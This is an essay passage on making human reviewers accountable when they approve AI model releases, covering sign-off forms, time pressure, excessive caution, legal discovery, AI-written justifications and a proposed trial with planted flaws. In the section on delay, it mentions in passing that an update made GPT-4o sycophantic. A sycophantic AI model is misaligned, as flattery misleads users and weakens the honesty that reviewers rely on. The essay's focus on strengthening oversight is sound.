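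A red-teamer reports what he tried, what his attempts covered and what he found. He need not certify that the model is safe, because he knows only about the attacks he made. Certifying it would also give him a position to defend if a colleague later found a flaw he had missed. He does have to rate the severity of each flaw he finds, and he should mark those ratings as provisional until testing ends.

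On the sign-off form, an auditor names the standard she applied and the evidence she could not see. The form should also offer "cannot tell" as an answer, because people who receive AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, as *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports.

A deployment reviewer answers for the decision and for any objection she leaves unresolved. The person who objected should confirm that she has described the objection fairly. A page like Ruth's would have shown the director of Marshall the engineers' arguments against launching Challenger.

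The person who signs off can fairly answer for the decision only if she was free to make a different one. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI system left each group with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

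Participants could also reject every action, but they rarely did. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was no real choice because it could not resolve the emergency. In the earlier emergencies, people with a single action made the best decisions, because the AI had left them the right one. So a person can feel less responsible and still perform better. But if Ruth can only approve a release, her signature mainly gives the company someone to blame, so a company that wants her own judgement has to let her refuse, postpone or restrict the release.

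### Delay and paperwork

The notice and the written conditions add little delay, because reviewers can deal with both while others prepare the tests. Reading the results and writing reasons might take Ruth two days, and Karim's additional attacks another two. A company that updates its models every week will not want to follow the full procedure each time. But it can't safely exempt every update that looks small, since OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be subtle. It could instead reserve the full procedure for changes that might cause serious harm and a random sample of the rest.

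Shortening the review may also make it worse, because hurried reviewers could complete every step of the procedure and still think poorly. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about industrial contamination in a town and asked them to write a reasoned decision. People without AI scored 2.75 on average when they had 10 minutes and 5.76 when they had 30.

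Paperwork is a harder problem, because people can fill in any form without thinking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* points out that a record of someone's reasoning may make a decision look well reasoned without describing how it was made. It proposes testing records by changing something and comparing the results, as well as by reading them. The panel could do this by asking Ruth what she would have decided if Karim's attachment attacks had all failed. If she would still have refused, the reasons she wrote down did not determine her decision.

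*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI in government, suggests auditing how quickly officials approve AI recommendations and how often they reject them. A reviewer who approves a 200-page file in five minutes has not read it. A reviewer who has never refused a release is harder to judge, because all the models they reviewed may have been sound.

A better check is to occasionally put a known flaw into a practice file and see whether reviewers find it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) recommends testing whether people can still detect an AI system's failures after using it repeatedly. In Spatola's own research, people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI became less able to notice even its obvious errors.

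### Excessive caution

People who expect to be questioned about a release may refuse approval too often, since a harmful release attracts more attention than a needless delay. Tetlock and Mellers want managers to tell analysts how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Larch's company did this with its nine-to-one rule, which sets a standard without revealing whether anyone thinks Larch meets it.

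A reviewer who fears leaks more than her employer does could get round the rule by writing 20 per cent when she believes the chance is 6 per cent. Tetlock and Mellers describe a related defence, in which an analyst who overestimated a threat says she made the right mistake, because underestimating it would have been worse. Ruth should therefore estimate the chance of a leak before she applies the company's threshold. The company can later compare her estimates with what happened, as Chang and colleagues did with forecasters, but the comparison won't mean much until there have been many releases. The company should also question refusals as closely as approvals, which a panel will almost have to do if it doesn't know the verdict.

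### Guessing what the audience wants

Drawing the panel by lot hides its members' opinions, but everyone still knows that the company hopes to sell Larch. Reviewers may also write for colleagues who aren't present, as the advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* seem to have done.

The panel should include people from different professions, because people in the same profession may lean the same way. Among the Dutch legal professionals who judged the chief executive of the bankrupt organisation, those in criminal law were harsher than the others and those in commercial law more lenient, though the groups were small. Reviewers will also learn over time which panel members are strict, so the company should keep changing the pool it draws them from.

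Reviewers who follow this procedure will still know something about their audience, unlike the students in 1989. At most, a company can probably keep reviewers from knowing which answer will satisfy their questioners. Managers can easily undo even that by casually mentioning the launch date.

### Candid notes in court

A reviewer who writes "this could leak medical records" may wonder how the sentence would look in a lawsuit. In US civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but copying in a lawyer does not by itself make an ordinary safety note privileged. Other countries have different rules, so a company should get legal advice before it tells reviewers who might read their notes.

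Unlike the experimenters in 1989, a company can't honestly promise that written thoughts will stay confidential, but it can promise to keep them out of performance reviews and to let nobody outside the panel read them without good reason.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can share certain analyses of medical errors with patient safety organisations without making them available to people who sue, though patients' original records remain available. AI safety reviews appear to have no equivalent protection. A similar law might make reviewers more candid, but it could also keep evidence from people a model has harmed, so legislators would have to decide which records it covered.

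Without such a law, a company might tell its reviewers to write less. That might not protect it, because employees can testify about what they knew, and a company with no notes will struggle to prove that it took a danger seriously. A note that records a worry, the test it led to and the result is good evidence of care, but a note of a worry that nobody answered is damaging. Legal risk therefore gives the company a reason to require replies to objections, like the one Ruth gave Karim.

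Some reviewers will remain nervous and raise their worst doubts only in conversation. The panel should let them, then write down what it decided to check as a result. If the company expects a lawsuit, it must not delete the notes, since courts can penalise the destruction of evidence. No experiment appears to have tested how much the fear of litigation changes what safety reviewers write.

### Passing the buck between opposed audiences

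Ruth may have to answer to a product team that wants Larch out this month and a safety committee that wants to wait. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied how people handle such demands. Participants read either strong arguments both for and against free trade, or strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. Some then expected to stay anonymous, some expected to justify their views to supporters of free trade, and some to both supporters and opponents.

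Participants' thinking was most complex when they had read strong arguments from both sides and expected to face both audiences. But they also tried to avoid answering at all by passing the decision to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were even willing to spend more time and energy to escape two opposed audiences.

So a company that cannot hide what the audience thinks can instead have the reviewer answer to two well-informed people who openly disagree and each make a good case. The experiment measured how people thought about free trade, not whether they were right, so applying it to release reviews is another extrapolation. More audiences may not be better. Tetlock told Beck that people with too many to satisfy can end up in "analysis paralysis".

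The company also has to make evasion difficult. Ruth could leave the decision to others by approving Larch "subject to the security team's view", or put it off by asking for "more testing". Both may be reasonable, so the company should not forbid them, but it can require her to name who will decide, by what date, and which result would settle the matter. A request for 60 attacks through linked files is specific enough to meet this requirement, unlike a request for more testing.

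An economic analysis by Schnedler concludes that naming one responsible person stops team members from leaving the work to each other only if the others are safe from punishment. If the company would punish everyone involved after a leak, putting Ruth's name on the form changes little. Karim and Helen should therefore answer for the accuracy of their own reports and not for her decision. That also gives Karim less reason to soften his findings to stay on good terms with whoever signs.

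### Justifications written by AI

A reviewer with ten files to clear can ask a language model to write her reasons. They may look better than what she would have written in the same time, but she may have skipped the thinking that makes writing them useful.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested the value of written reasons directly, which fills part of the gap noted earlier in the research on automated advice. Students on a data science course each wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions had deliberate faults, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. The researchers randomly assigned 129 students to accept or reject each suggestion either with or without writing a brief reason each time.

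| Suggestions accepted | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions. They did not become more suspicious of everything, since the small difference for sound suggestions was within chance. They had to explain both acceptances and rejections, so the rule did not make disagreeing harder than agreeing. Because they worked anonymously, the benefit came from having to write down their reasons, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of answering to a particular person.

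Many of the reasons were poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Tao and colleagues cannot tell why the requirement worked when so much of the writing was superficial. It may have slowed students down enough to look at the suggestions again. If so, a reviewer who gets her reasons from an AI in ten seconds would lose most of the benefit.

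No experiment appears to have tested reviewers who let an AI justify their verdicts, but other results suggest they would be too easily satisfied with what it wrote. In the first of three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people who consulted an AI about reasoning puzzles followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the AI raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, although the AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles. In another experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers they rejected from 20 to 42 per cent, but release reviewers rarely get feedback that quickly.

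AI-written reasons may mislead the panel too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when it explained them, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. That analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with the 2025 tutoring experiment *AI Knows Best?*, in which an AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its errors.

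A complete ban on AI would be hard to enforce and might deprive reviewers of useful criticism. The better question is when they should use it. Zhi and colleagues gave some people a chatbot only for the first third of the task and others only for the last third:

| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| AI throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| AI in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
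| No AI | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With only 10 minutes, people did significantly better with early access to AI than with late access. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, though no difference between individual 30-minute groups was statistically significant. People who had 30 minutes and late access also wrote less one-sidedly than those without AI, and made about as many arguments.

Ruth should therefore write her own reasons first, then ask an AI which objections she has missed, and mark anything she adds as a result. This may make her work worse if she has only ten minutes, but nobody should approve a release that quickly. The panel can then ask her to explain her main reason aloud, without the document. A reviewer who has not thought about it will probably struggle, though a fluent speaker might still sound convincing.

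### A trial with planted flaws

A company, university or government institute could run the trial of early and late notice suggested earlier without waiting for a real model to cause harm. Participants would have experience testing software or AI. Each would spend half a day reviewing a file on an invented model, containing eight safety claims and the relevant test results. The results would support four claims and contradict the other four, but only a careful reader would notice the contradictions.

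All eight claims should be in one file, because participants can be given late notice only once. If they judged eight separate files and learned after reading the first that they would have to explain themselves, they would have early notice for the other seven.

The organisers would randomly assign people to five groups of 70:

| Group | When they learn they must explain themselves | What they write first |
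|---|---|---|
| A | Before reading | Reasons |
| B | Before reading | Verdicts |
| C | After reading, before any verdict | Reasons |
| D | After reading, before any verdict | Verdicts |
| E | After giving verdicts | Verdicts |

Comparing groups A and B with C and D would show the effect of early notice, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of writing reasons first. Group E has no duty to explain its verdicts until it has handed them in, so the verdicts would show how people perform without accountability. The group's response afterwards would show what happens when an organisation unexpectedly demands reasons for a decision, which none of the three experiments from the 1980s tested.

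The groups need to be fairly large, because professionals usually respond to accountability less than students do. Suppose late notice leads people to miss 40 per cent of the flaws and early notice 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 350 judgements of flawed claims on each side if every judgement were independent. One person's four judgements will tend to resemble each other, which might raise the number by a factor of 1.6:

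350 × 1.6 ÷ 4 = 140 people on each side

Groups A to D provide exactly that for both main comparisons. Comparisons with group E alone would detect only larger differences.

The main measures would be the share of flawed claims that people accept (missed flaws) and the share of sound claims that they reject (false alarms). Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of how well people tell flawed claims from sound ones:

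d′ = z(share of flaws caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one group catches 60 per cent of flaws with 10 per cent false alarms, and another catches 80 per cent with 30 per cent false alarms. Their scores are 1.54 and 1.37. The second group missed half as many flaws but was slightly worse at telling flawed claims from sound ones.

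Participants would also give a probability that each claim is false. After they submit their verdicts, the researchers would show everyone a new result that plainly refutes one of the flawed claims, and count how many of those who had accepted that claim change their minds. If commitment causes bolstering in this kind of work, people who gave their verdicts first should change their minds less often.

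Participants should be free to reread the file, as they are at work, and software should record whether they do. If group C rereads after its late notice and then does as well as group A, a company that forgot to give early notice could tell its reviewers to reread the evidence. Colleagues might warn each other about the interview, so each company's staff should take part on the same day. The researchers should balance the professions across the groups, publish their analysis plan beforehand, and keep whoever scores the written reasons from knowing which group wrote them.

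Participants in this trial may be more alert than reviewers doing routine work. People in a trial expect to find flaws, and half of the claims in this one would be false, which is probably far more than in a real release file. If the first trial is promising, a company could add one known flaw to a real release file, as long as someone outside the review keeps track of it and corrects the file before anyone decides on the release.
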